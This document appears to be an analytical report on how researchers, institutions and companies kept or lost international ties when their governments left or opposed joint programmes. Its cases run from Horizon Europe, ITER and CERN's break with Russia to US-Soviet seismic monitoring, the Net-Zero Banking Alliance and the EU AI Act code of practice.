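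The deadlock over the timetable began before the US government stopped attending. Governments first failed to agree in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, and the United States did not miss a session until 2025. American diplomats might have helped to break the deadlock since then, but their presence had not been enough at either 2024 session. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, warned that countries could have to decide their next steps without an agreed scientific view on questions such as whether some of the warming can be reversed.

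The session resumed online in December, and early on the 4th governments agreed on a budget for 2027, less than four weeks before the existing one ran out. They put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced in a press release that work could continue on all the planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

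In April, Skea said that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. Unless that deadline was flexible, at least one of the reports will now not be ready for the stocktake.

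## Universities and laboratories whose country is outside a joint research programme

American universities could keep nominating IPCC authors at little cost. A shared research programme is harder to stay in, since its members pay for it and usually reserve grants and leading roles for their own researchers. British and Swiss scientists spent several years outside Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, and American fusion scientists spent about four years outside ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Established groups mostly kept working with their foreign colleagues, but they could not lead the joint work or help decide what it would be.

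The British and Swiss governments both wanted their researchers in Horizon Europe. Britain lost its place by leaving the EU in 2020, and Switzerland by breaking off talks on a wider agreement with the EU in May 2021. Both governments then spent heavily to keep their researchers involved. The two cases therefore indicate how much participation universities can keep with their government's help, which is probably more than they could keep against its wishes.

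### What association buys

Horizon Europe runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of about €95 billion. Its excellent-science pillar includes the prestigious European Research Council (ERC) grants for individual scientists. The collaborative pillar, which is the largest, pays teams from several countries to work on topics such as health, energy and computing.

A country's status determines what its researchers can do. SERI's *Swiss Participation in the European Union’s research and innovation programmes and initiatives* (2023), a report by the Swiss state secretariat for research, describes three kinds of participant:

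- EU member states take part automatically, pay through the EU budget and help determine the content of the calls for proposals.
- Associated countries sign an agreement and pay a mandatory contribution. Their researchers receive EU grants directly, and their officials generally sit on the programme's committees as observers, where they have some influence.
- Non-associated countries pay nothing and have no place on the committees. Their researchers can join most collaborative projects but normally have to bring their own money, and they cannot hold grants meant for a single institution.

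Horizon Europe also introduced a rule that researchers from non-associated countries cannot coordinate projects, according to SERI's *The Impact of Switzerland’s Participation in the EU Framework Programmes* (2026). The coordinator leads the team and represents it in dealings with the EU.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can close calls in strategic fields to countries outside the EU, even if they are associated with the research programme. The Commission had to assess Switzerland before Swiss researchers could enter the restricted calls on artificial intelligence and quantum technology. They gained access to the 2025 calls in April 2025 and to the 2026–2027 calls that December, according to SERI's *Status update* (2025).

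### Replacing the grants

The British government promised to pay for any Horizon Europe grant that a British applicant won while the country was outside the programme. Applicants entered the EU's competitions as before, and the EU's reviewers judged their bids. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, then paid the British winners' share of collaborative grants without judging the science again. Its *Horizon Europe Guarantee* (2022) required these winners to stay in the project as an "Associated Partner".

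By April 2026 UKRI had offered 4,386 of these grants, worth £2.2 billion. About half the money went to collaborative projects. Another £820 million went to 537 scientists who had won an ERC competition but received a British grant in place of the European one.

Swiss researchers could not enter European Research Council competitions after 2021, so the Swiss National Science Foundation set up substitute competitions modelled on them. The government paid directly for Swiss partners in the roughly two-thirds of calls that remained open. For 2021–2024 it set aside CHF 1,822 million for those partners and CHF 829 million for the substitutes, according to SERI's *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (2025). In June 2025 the government expected requests to exceed the available funds, so it added CHF 75 million and ranked the outstanding requests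 by priority.

British and Swiss access to the ERC seems to have differed because of diplomacy. Britain was still negotiating its association, while Switzerland had ended its talks. Swissinfo reported that when those talks resumed in March 2024, the EU let Swiss scientists compete for one type of ERC grant again, with the Swiss government paying. The British had had a similar arrangement all along.

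A national replacement for an ERC grant can fund the same experiments, but it is awarded in a smaller competition. Haering, Leimgruber and Wirth (2025), in *Mehrwert der EU-Programme für die Schweiz*, concluded from documents and interviews with 46 experts that Swiss replacement funding was useful as a temporary measure but could not replace international competition. Some ERC winners moved to universities in the EU and took their grants with them.

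### Fewer invitations

British participation fell despite the guarantee. The figures below come from the UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024* and also cover Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020.

| UK share of | Peak | 2023 | 2024, after association |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funding | 16.0% (2015) | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Excellent-science funding | 21.2% (2014) | 11.0% | 14.3% |
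| Collaborative funding | 13.4% (2015) | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Coordinators of collaborative projects | 12.4% (2015) | none allowed | 5.6% |

Much of the fall came before Britain lost any rights. Its overall share in 2024 was about the same as in 2018 or 2019, so roughly two-thirds of the drop from the peak had happened by then. British institutions could coordinate projects until the end of Horizon 2020, but their share of coordinators had already fallen to 2.7% in 2020. The decline began around the 2016 vote to leave the EU, apparently because teams were planning for an exclusion that might never happen.

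Fewer bids included a British applicant, and their share of all eligible proposals fell from a third in 2016 to 19% in 2023. The bids that did include one do not seem to have got worse. Their success rate reached 19.6% in 2022, the highest in the eleven years, although the mix of competitions also affects that rate.

Universities plausibly blamed uncertainty over Britain's participation. One told a survey for Universities UK's *Realising our potential* (2026) that established European partners had not wanted "to include us in their application as a beneficiary given the uncertainty". The government repeatedly extended its guarantee, but a team preparing a bid still had to guess what Britain's status would be when the project began. Another university thought the guarantee had not convinced its own staff, let alone its EU partners. These universities were campaigning for association, but their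 accounts fit the government's figures.

The scale of the damage is less certain than it appears in the table. For 2021–2023 the government counted successful proposals, because British winners had no EU grants to count, and it warns that these years are not directly comparable with the others. Universities UK instead added British guarantee money to the total, and put the country's share of excellent-science funding at 8% in 2023, compared with the government's 11%. Both put the share at about 14% in 2024, so it rose by about three percentage points on the government's figures and six on those of Universities UK.

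Swiss researchers seem to have kept up more of their participation. They took part in projects 2,269 times under the calls of 2021–2024, or about 570 times a year, compared with an average of 710 a year under Horizon 2020. Their participation fell by a fifth while about a third of the calls were closed to them, so they were at least as active as before in the calls they could still enter.

One explanation is that Switzerland's position, though worse, was clearer. A German professor who invited a Swiss laboratory in 2022 knew that it could not lead the project and that the Swiss government would fund its part. Switzerland also had experience as a non-associated country from 1987 to 2003. But the Swiss baseline may make the result look better than it was, since it includes an earlier exclusion. In 2014 Swiss voters backed limits on immigration, the government did not sign an agreement extending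 free movement to Croatia, and the EU shut Switzerland out of Horizon 2020 for several months. Partial association followed that September and full association in 2017. By 2018 the Swiss share of participations was 2.4%, down from 3.2% in the previous programme, and its share of coordinators had fallen by a third, from 3.9% to 2.6%, according to SERI's *Facts and figures on Switzerland’s participation in the European Framework Programmes* (2018).

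### Who leads and who sets the topics

Experienced professors who lose the right to coordinate projects can still receive invitations from friends, and Haering and colleagues found that established Swiss groups kept up their networks. Younger scientists were worse off, because the government's direct funding helped only those whom a foreign team had already asked to join, and few foreign teams had heard of them. They also missed the years in which they would have run a first international project, so the exclusion made it hard for them to build the personal trust that can keep established researchers connected.

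Swiss companies lost influence over the EU's research agenda. ID Quantique, a Geneva firm of about a hundred people that makes quantum security equipment, had advised the European Commission on its research programmes and policy, but lost that role to growing competitors. Several larger companies told Haering and colleagues that EU firms had similarly taken the seats Swiss firms had left in EU working groups. Large companies could still join projects through branches in the EU, but then neither the money nor the research came to Switzerland.

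An association of Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical companies commissioned that study and Novartis paid for it, and both wanted Switzerland back in the programme. Its account of lost influence is still credible, because the rules keep non-associated countries off the committees that discuss the calls. British universities also told Universities UK that they had been marginalised because they could not lead projects or influence funding priorities, and 89% of those surveyed disagreed that a long-term British fund would be better than association.

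### The way back in

Universities and funders in Switzerland and the UK campaigned to return. The Stick to Science campaign called for the EU to readmit both countries quickly, as the SNSF's *European research excellence in times of non-association* explains. Swiss universities also passed a joint resolution asking their government to secure full participation by the end of 2022, but there was no deal by then. Both returns had to wait for a political settlement outside science. Britain and the EU first resolved their dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland, and Switzerland and the EU negotiated a broad package of agreements. The campaigns may have kept research high on the agenda, but they could not speed up the settlements much.

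Britain agreed terms for joining Horizon Europe on 7 September 2023 and became an associated country on 1 January 2024. It did not have to pay for the years it had missed, according to Physics World's *Delight as UK strikes deal to join the EU’s flagship Horizon Europe* (2023). It returned with observers on the programme's committees, but without the member-state status it had held before 2020.

From January 2025, Swiss researchers could again apply for almost all EU calls and lead projects, even though the association agreement was still unsigned. Switzerland and the EU signed it on 10 November and backdated the association to the start of the year, according to SERI's *Status update* (2025). Swissinfo (2025) reported that the government asked parliament for CHF 666 million to cover the EU research programmes in 2025. The agreement applies only provisionally until Switzerland ratifies the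 wider package, so Swiss researchers again have to tell partners that their status could change.

British institutions recovered in individual grants before collaborative ones. In 2024 they won more of the ERC's grants for senior scientists than institutions in any other country. A scientist can write an ERC application alone, and British scientists had never stopped entering the competitions. Collaborative bids need partners who have agreed on roles months in advance. In July 2025, eighteen months after association, the Russell Group of large research universities estimated that Britain was winning only 60–70% of the collaborative grants it used to, according to Science|Business' *UK at 60-70% of past performance in Horizon collaborations, says Russell Group* (2025).

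By 2024, according to government figures, British universities and research institutes had each regained roughly a third of the funding share they had lost since their peaks, while companies had regained less than a tenth. The recovery was slow partly because the September 2023 deal came after many deadlines for projects starting in 2024, as Science|Business' *Statistics show the UK is losing out compared to grants received* points out.

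Switzerland's first year back in Horizon Europe went well. Its institutions submitted a record number of applications in 2025, according to Euresearch (2025), the national advice network for applicants. By the time Swissinfo published *Switzerland successfully returns to Horizon Europe science programme*, they had won 80 grants worth about €160 million, according to ERC figures. It is too early to tell whether Swiss groups will lead as many collaborative projects as they once did.

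### American fusion scientists outside ITER

Switzerland's exclusion also stopped its companies from winning work on ITER after 2020, because it had belonged to the project through the EU. The United States had spent a longer period outside ITER two decades earlier, when the project had a design but no building site.

The United States, the EU, Japan and Russia began designing ITER as equal partners in 1992. Congress objected to the cost and doubted that anyone would build the machine, so it stopped funding American work on the project, and the United States left in 1999. The joint design office in San Diego closed, leaving those in Germany and Japan. By 2001 the remaining partners had finished designing a smaller machine that would cost about half as much. The partners had begun looking for a cheaper design before the United States left, but Americans had no say in the final version.

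ITER's designers still needed results from American laboratories after the United States left the project. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds very hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field. Nobody had built one so large, so physicists had to predict its behaviour from smaller ones. Two of the best were American: DIII-D in San Diego, which the company General Atomics runs for the Department of Energy, and Alcator C-Mod at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers set up closely matched plasmas in these and in European and Japanese machines, then compared the results to see how the physics changed with size. Separate international agreements covered such exchanges, and the American withdrawal from ITER did not cancel them.

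The physicists also worked together formally through the International Tokamak Physics Activity. In 2001 it took over the task of collecting results from tokamaks around the world, which expert groups attached to ITER had done before. American scientists were full participants alongside those of the three ITER partners. The activity covered the physics of burning plasmas, which heat themselves mainly through their own fusion reactions, in any tokamak, so a country could contribute without belonging to ITER, although the results were useful mostly to ITER.

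In July 2002 more than 200 fusion scientists met for two weeks at Snowmass, Colorado, to assess what the United States should do next. They compared three proposed machines: ITER, a smaller American design called FIRE, and an Italian one called Ignitor. They judged that each could produce valuable results and did not choose between them, but they agreed that ITER would test the most physics and technology together. In September the Department of Energy's fusion advisers used this assessment in recommending that the United States join the ITER negotiations, with FIRE as the fallback if ITER failed. In December a National Research Council committee also recommended joining, and on 30 January 2003 President Bush announced that the United States would do so.

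The surviving ties clearly fed into this decision. The scientists at Snowmass could judge a design that others had completed because they had gone on working with its physicists and on its open problems. How much difference that made is harder to say, since the new design had also halved the cost that Congress objected to. (The wider evidence on whether such ties speed a country's return comes later.)

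When the members signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006, the United States took on about 9% of the construction, down from an equal quarter share in the design phase. Some of that reduction would have happened even without the US withdrawal, because China, South Korea and India had joined and Europe, as host, took the largest share.

### Three absences compared

| | UK, 2021–2023 | Switzerland, 2021–2024 | US and ITER, 1999–2003 |
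|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the surviving ties | UK government, through the guarantee | Swiss government, through direct funding and substitute grants | US government, through its domestic fusion programme |
| Roles that closed | Coordinating collaborative projects; holding ERC grants | Coordinating any project; ERC competitions until 2024; about a third of all calls | Design team and project decisions |
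| Recovery | ERC grants within a year; collaborative grants at 60–70% after eighteen months | Record applications in the first year | Negotiations within weeks; construction agreement after almost four years |
| What happened to the work | European teams formed without British partners | EU competitors took seats in working groups | The other partners finished the design |

A national government paid in every case. No university or laboratory could have raised £2.2 billion or kept a large tokamak running by itself. If a government left a research programme and cut the related funding at home, its scientists might keep their contacts but would have much less to offer them.

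Money also could not restore the roles that had closed. A team wants a leader who will still be eligible when the project starts, and the members that fund a programme have little reason to let non-members decide how to spend the money. Researchers in all three countries therefore lost leadership roles and influence over programme design, though they kept working with foreign colleagues.

How long that loss lasts depends on how often a project makes its main decisions. Horizon Europe issues new calls for proposals every year, so a British university that missed the chance to lead in 2022 could try again in 2024. ITER's partners settled the main features of their machine once, while the United States was outside the project.

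## Scientific ties between rival powers

The United States left the ITER fusion project over its cost, and no government objected to American physicists comparing results with the project's designers. Contact is harder to keep up when the governments are military rivals or one of them is at war. American scientists still set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site in 1986, and American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for two decades from 1992. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended most of its Russian ties in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. In each case, contact lasted only while both sides' governments tolerated it. Contact was easier to defend when it had a narrow subject and gave each side information that side could not get alone.

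### Seismometers near the test sites

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban, according to a July 1986 news report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

On 28 May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to show that verification of a nuclear test ban was possible. They planned three seismic stations around each country's main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives a second aim of improving estimates of the tests' power. A 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it.

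Seismologists estimate the power of an underground explosion from the size of the waves it sends through the rock. If the rock absorbs little of the energy, a modest explosion can look like a large one from far away. Instruments close to the site let seismologists measure this absorption and detect much smaller blasts.

Researchers from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July, as they reported in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. By November they had surface instruments running at three places in Kazakhstan, and the Soviets had almost finished building permanent stations there. The next seismometers were to go into boreholes 300 feet deep, where they could detect an explosion of a few tons at the test site, tens of thousands of times smaller than the treaty limit. In September 1987 the joint team set off three large chemical explosions in the region to check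 the stations' sensitivity and measure how efficiently the rock carried high-frequency waves.

The NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year on the project, its largest ever. It hired the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego to install and operate the stations.

### Permission from two governments

On the Soviet side this was a state project. The Communist Party leadership approved it in a Central Committee resolution, *On building seismic stations* (1986), dated the day the Americans set up the first station. Six senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, had set out their views in a memo two weeks earlier. The committee put Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, in charge of the Soviet team and told its propaganda department to publicise the work with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

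The NRDC needed the administration's tolerance more than its approval. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project publicly, but other officials gave it what the NRDC called "quiet encouragement". The administration controlled the project mainly through visas. Soviet seismologists came to the United States in November 1986 to help choose the American sites, but the administration would let them visit those sites only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American device for measuring large explosions. President Reagan had been inviting the Soviets to see CORRTEX since April. The Soviets replied that seismologists were the wrong delegation for that.

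The NRDC went ahead without the visits. Americans could install the stations in Nevada and California themselves and send the data to San Diego by microwave link. The NRDC could do this because it was a private organisation using its own money and working on American soil. The project in Kazakhstan, however, could not have started without the Central Committee.

### The official experiment of 1988

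Two years later, the governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. Using the CORRTEX method, technicians ran a coaxial cable down the hole alongside the bomb and determined the explosion's power from how fast the blast shortened the cable. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the Nuclear Museum that this was the first time the Americans had really worked "hand-in-hand" with the Soviet weapons complex.

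How much the NRDC's project contributed to this is debatable. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes years of distrust over verification that gave both governments a pretext for delay. According to the paper, the talks began to move after scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had not exceeded the test limit, as its accusers believed it had. Both authors work at the Moscow institute that supplied the Soviet seismologists, so they may be generous to the project.

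The stations influenced Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for one year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC reported that, before the vote, several moderates had taken the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to inspection were changing. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate that autumn.

But the official experiment used the method Reagan had proposed before the NRDC signed its agreement, and it served the administration's goal of better verification for the 1974 treaty. The seismologists most likely contributed by setting a precedent. Soviet officials had already accepted American scientists and instruments near their test site, so admitting them to the site itself was a smaller step. The treaty came into force in 1990, without the halt to testing that the NRDC had wanted.

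### The weapons laboratories

The 1988 experiment also introduced American and Soviet weapons scientists to each other. According to an interview published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American remarked over a meal after one of the tests that the measurements had gone well, and a Soviet scientist replied that they should be doing joint science instead.

According to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, the Soviet weapons official Viktor Mikhailov invited American weapons scientists in 1990 to the secret cities where his country designed its bombs. Their hosts had research proposals ready when they arrived. Hecker then struggled to get permission from the US government. The energy secretary, James Watkins, agreed in early December 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed.

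In February 1992 the directors of the Russian laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk visited Livermore and Los Alamos. Two weeks later, Los Alamos's director, Siegfried Hecker, and Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, made the return visit. Hecker (2017) recalled that Yuli Khariton, who had led the Soviet bomb programme's scientific work, was waiting for them at the airfield in a cold wind. *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996) quotes Khariton as saying, "I've been waiting forty years for this."

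The scientists began with basic research, which built trust that helped them move on to more sensitive work. They were trying to reduce the risk that Russia's impoverished nuclear complex would lose weapons, bomb material or experts to whoever would pay (Hecker, 2023, *Epilogue*). The two sides could work on protecting warheads and material without revealing how their weapons worked. In *Doomed to Cooperate* (2023), a Russian participant who vetted projects for a centre that gave weapons scientists civilian work considered the safety and security of warheads "important and not too sensitive" for cooperation.

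Several thousand scientists and engineers eventually took part in the programme, according to CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*. Hecker, one of the programme's leaders, points out that nobody stole or sold a Russian nuclear weapon in the quarter-century after the Soviet collapse, and that little nuclear material went missing. Nobody can know how the Russian complex would have fared without the programme, but it gave each side a direct view of how the other looked after its stockpile, which neither could have had from outside.

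The cooperation was already shrinking when the crisis over Ukraine began in February 2014. After that, Washington and Moscow both refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences. Washington was willing to continue security work but withheld approval for science and nuclear energy projects, while Moscow welcomed those projects but no longer wanted help securing its own nuclear complex. According to Hecker, each government treated what the other wanted as a favour to withhold.

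The legal basis for cooperation still existed in agreements that the governments had signed in the previous five years but left unused. The scientists also still trusted one another, which Hecker called a "reservoir of good will". But they could not meet, because they worked for the governments that had to approve any meeting.

### CERN's break with Russia

At CERN, the other countries ended cooperation with Russia. Russia was an observer, never a member state, and its institutes took part under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave notice. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

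The CERN Council, where member states vote, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022 and barred new projects with Russian institutions. In December 2023 the Council decided to let CERN's agreements with Russia and its ally Belarus expire (CERN, 2023). Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024.

Counts of the people who lost access vary. *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024), an AFP report in The Moscow Times, put the number at about 500 two months before the deadline, while The Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) put it at about 350 on the day itself. Both figures are far below 1,000, mainly because several hundred of the original group belonged to an institute in Dubna that kept its own agreement.

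CERN's rule depended on a scientist's employer, not nationality. Under *Changes in institute affiliation*, a Russian who found a post at an institute elsewhere could keep working without interruption, provided the new employer met the usual conditions. The contracts of everyone else at a Russian institute ended automatically on 30 November. They had to return the cards that let them live in Switzerland or France, although they could ask for two more months to settle their affairs.

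Colleagues spent two and a half years helping people find new employers. They gave priority to scientists the experiments could not easily spare, and to a few dozen who could not or did not want to return to Russia, some because they had signed statements against the government. About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year so they could finish their theses.

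Changing employers saved the 90 scientists' careers but did little to preserve the link with Russia. They now take part on behalf of institutes in other countries, and what they learn no longer reaches a Russian laboratory. The older contacts they keep are personal, and these may matter if institutional cooperation resumes.

CERN could absorb the loss of Russia's contributions. CERN and its partners had to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year to run experiments and another 50 million, over time, for upgrade equipment that Russia had promised. Researchers on the experiments trained others to take over Russian tasks. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research, thought they had succeeded in most cases but accepted that some science might suffer.

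### The exception for Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, is formally an international organisation. Eastern bloc countries founded it in 1956 as a counterpart to CERN, and the two have worked together since 1957. Until 1990, the institute was the only way for many East European scientists to take part in CERN's research, according to CERN's *JINR (Observer status suspended)*.

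In June 2024 the CERN Council voted on whether to end this agreement too. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reported that thirteen of the 23 member states wanted to end it, short of the necessary two-thirds. Hungary was the only country to clearly oppose ending it, and many others abstained, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, justified the exception by pointing to the institute's international organisation.

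CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) now runs until January 2030. CERN's *FAQ for those affiliated to JINR* allows the institute's staff to keep existing contracts until the agreement ends, but rules out new ones. A physicist told The Insider (2024) that this "destroys scientific schools, because they cannot exist without young people".

Russian officials also stopped scientists from joining the Dubna institute in order to stay at CERN. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state nuclear research centre, forbade its staff and those of affiliated institutes to do so. He claimed that most Russian specialists at CERN worked for Kurchatov and called their return "basically a gift".

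*Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) reports that in November 2025, 244 people from Dubna, including family members, still had access to CERN's sites, and another 80 researchers could use its computing systems. The total was still about 320 in May 2026. No newcomers are allowed, so the group can only shrink as people retire or move on.

### Why some contacts lasted longer

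Contact needed permission from both sides, so either could end it. Moscow could have stopped the NRDC's work, though Washington could not easily have done so. Both governments stopped contact between the laboratories. At CERN, the member states excluded most Russian institutes, and Kovalchuk kept many of those institutes' scientists from using the one remaining way to take part.

Contact on a narrow subject is easier to permit because officials can see what they are allowing. Seismologists needed access to rock but not to bomb designs, and weapons laboratories could discuss locks and alarms without discussing warheads. But a narrow subject did not protect cooperation when countries objected to the other government itself. CERN does no weapons research and publishes its results openly, yet its member states still ended cooperation with Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

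How hard a partner's contribution is to replace seems to matter more. No instrument elsewhere could do the job of a seismometer in Kazakhstan, whereas CERN could replace its Russian contributions with money and training. The EU has imposed sanctions on Russia but still works with it at ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) links this to the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology. Russia is also a full member of ITER, which gives it a much stronger legal position than it had at CERN, and it is hard to tell whether that position or the EU's reliance has protected its participation.

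The laboratory programme ended in 2014 even though it provided irreplaceable information. Both countries accepted being less sure about the other's nuclear security as a result. These examples also call for caution because the successful exchanges became famous, whereas one that a ministry refused at the start would have left little trace.

### Legitimacy and leaks

Critics say that such contact gives a hostile government respectability and useful knowledge. The first criticism had some truth even in 1986, since the Soviet leadership ordered publicity for the NRDC project as soon as it approved the work. A defender could answer that the seismometers recorded the same waves whatever the Soviets' motives were. The Americans accepted the publicity in exchange for data they could check themselves.

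Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's largest experiments, makes a serious case against the Dubna institute. Russia pays more than 80% of the institute's budget and provides 93% of its staff. The institute is across the river from Raduga, a design bureau whose cruise missiles have hit Ukrainian apartment blocks and a children's hospital. It trains specialists with local military companies, has listed Raduga as a participant in a computing project, and has tested equipment for physics experiments on Raduga's premises. At least 80 of its 212 Russian partners are under sanctions by one or more governments. It also works with institutes that Russia has taken over in occupied Ukraine, and Hryn'ova argues that this makes its foreign partners help the occupation look normal.

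These links are well documented. The evidence that they carry knowledge from CERN into weapons is less direct, and Hryn'ova concludes only that scientists kept access to technologies that "could be transferred" to military users. Still, with Raduga nearby, a partner might reasonably refuse to take that risk. Marsollier replied to similar accusations that CERN does only peaceful research and that its relations with Dubna had become symbolic. But visitors could still use skills from peaceful research in Geneva for military work at home, and relations involving about 320 people are hard to call symbolic.

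Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the CERN Council, and Kovalchuk both wanted the agreement ended, but for opposite reasons. Grynyov called it a "backdoor" for Russian spies, while Kovalchuk described it as a Western scheme to exploit Russian scientists.

Some physicists reply that excluding Russians from CERN carries security risks of its own. Sasha Glazov, who grew up in Dubna and works at a German laboratory, told Physics Today that young Russians without access to CERN may turn to China or use their skills for military work. Others want to maintain contact so that cooperation can resume after the war. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow for the US government and others, doubts that contact is needed now. Sher expects relationships to resume once the fighting stops and favours boycotting the Dubna institute if its scientists discuss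 helping the war effort.

Hecker's answer to critics of the laboratory programme is stronger than any of these. American scientists helped Russia guard its warheads because a stolen one would have endangered Americans too, and Hecker says neither side gave away national security information. Even so, the help strengthened a military supplier. Hryn'ova notes that Tensor, a factory in Dubna, began equipping the Russian defence ministry with security systems under an American programme in the 1990s. Washington accepted that because it wanted the sites guarded. Particle physicists cannot make the same argument to their governments, because a discovery at CERN does not make either side safer.

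## When companies keep international commitments their government rejects

Unlike the American and Russian weapons scientists, who needed their governments' permission to meet, a private company can usually keep a promise it has made abroad without permission. But its government can penalise it for doing so. Six large US banks left a UN-backed climate alliance soon after the 2024 election, and the alliance closed within a year. Yet most leading US AI developers signed an EU code of practice that the Trump administration criticised, and were still signatories more than a year later.

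A simple explanation for the difference is that companies keep a commitment if foreign law or access to a foreign market requires it, or if they gain from it directly, and drop it when keeping it would lose them more at home than they gain.

### The banks' climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative. Its aim was for banks to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments and help the economy reach net zero by 2050. Mark Carney, later Canada's prime minister, helped establish it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Pauses as Future Hangs on Upcoming Vote*. TerraDaily reported that the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak.

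Banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Six large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, quit around the turn of the year, before Trump took office and ordered the withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. They acted on what they expected to happen, as did the research teams that stopped inviting British partners after the 2016 referendum.

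Some US lawmakers also alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, according to *Net-Zero Banking Alliance folds after mass exodus by members*. The allegation was awkward because the alliance's purpose was to get rival banks to take a common approach to setting climate targets. A bank could set the same targets alone with less legal risk. No foreign law required it to belong, and it could read the alliance's guidance without being a member.

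The alliance tried to make membership easier. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility in its climate guidance, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). In August it paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing the membership body with a set of guidelines. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. ESG Dive called it the second UN-aligned net-zero group in finance to stop operating that year. The first, an initiative for asset managers, had suspended its work soon after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January.

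Canadian and Japanese lenders followed the American banks out of the alliance, and the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections* reports that major British members left too. Their countries had all stayed in the Paris Agreement, so the simple account explains these departures less well than the American ones. These banks may have feared US antitrust law because they also do business in the United States, or they may have seen less point in restricting their own lending once their largest American competitors had left. Under either explanation, American pressure affected banks based in other countries.

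Banks can still use the published guidance and keep their own climate targets, but they no longer answer to an alliance for those targets. This is closer to private compliance than to participation. America Is All In, which also has business members, has outlasted the banks' alliance, but it does not ask competing lenders to coordinate their business.

### A voluntary code attached to a law

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer AI models in the EU. It is a law rather than an international agreement, so the United States had no membership to give up. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet these duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant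 only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

A company that signs the code can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it. One that does not sign has the same legal duties but must prove by other means that it meets them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

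Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the US companies on the Commission's list of full signatories in September 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign.

The Trump administration treated American companies as victims, accusing the Commission of forcing them to sign. The lawmakers who attacked the banking alliance, by contrast, had accused the banks themselves of breaking the law. An AI developer could therefore sign the code with little risk at home, and signing made it easier to obey a law that it could escape only by leaving the European market.

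Meta could refuse to sign the code without losing access to the European market, because access depends on obeying the Act. It has as much reason as its rivals to want European customers, and by refusing it gave up only the convenience of the code. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of the EU's influence over American companies. A better measure is whether they change what they do when the Commission starts to enforce the Act.

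### The first enforcement

The Commission could not punish anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

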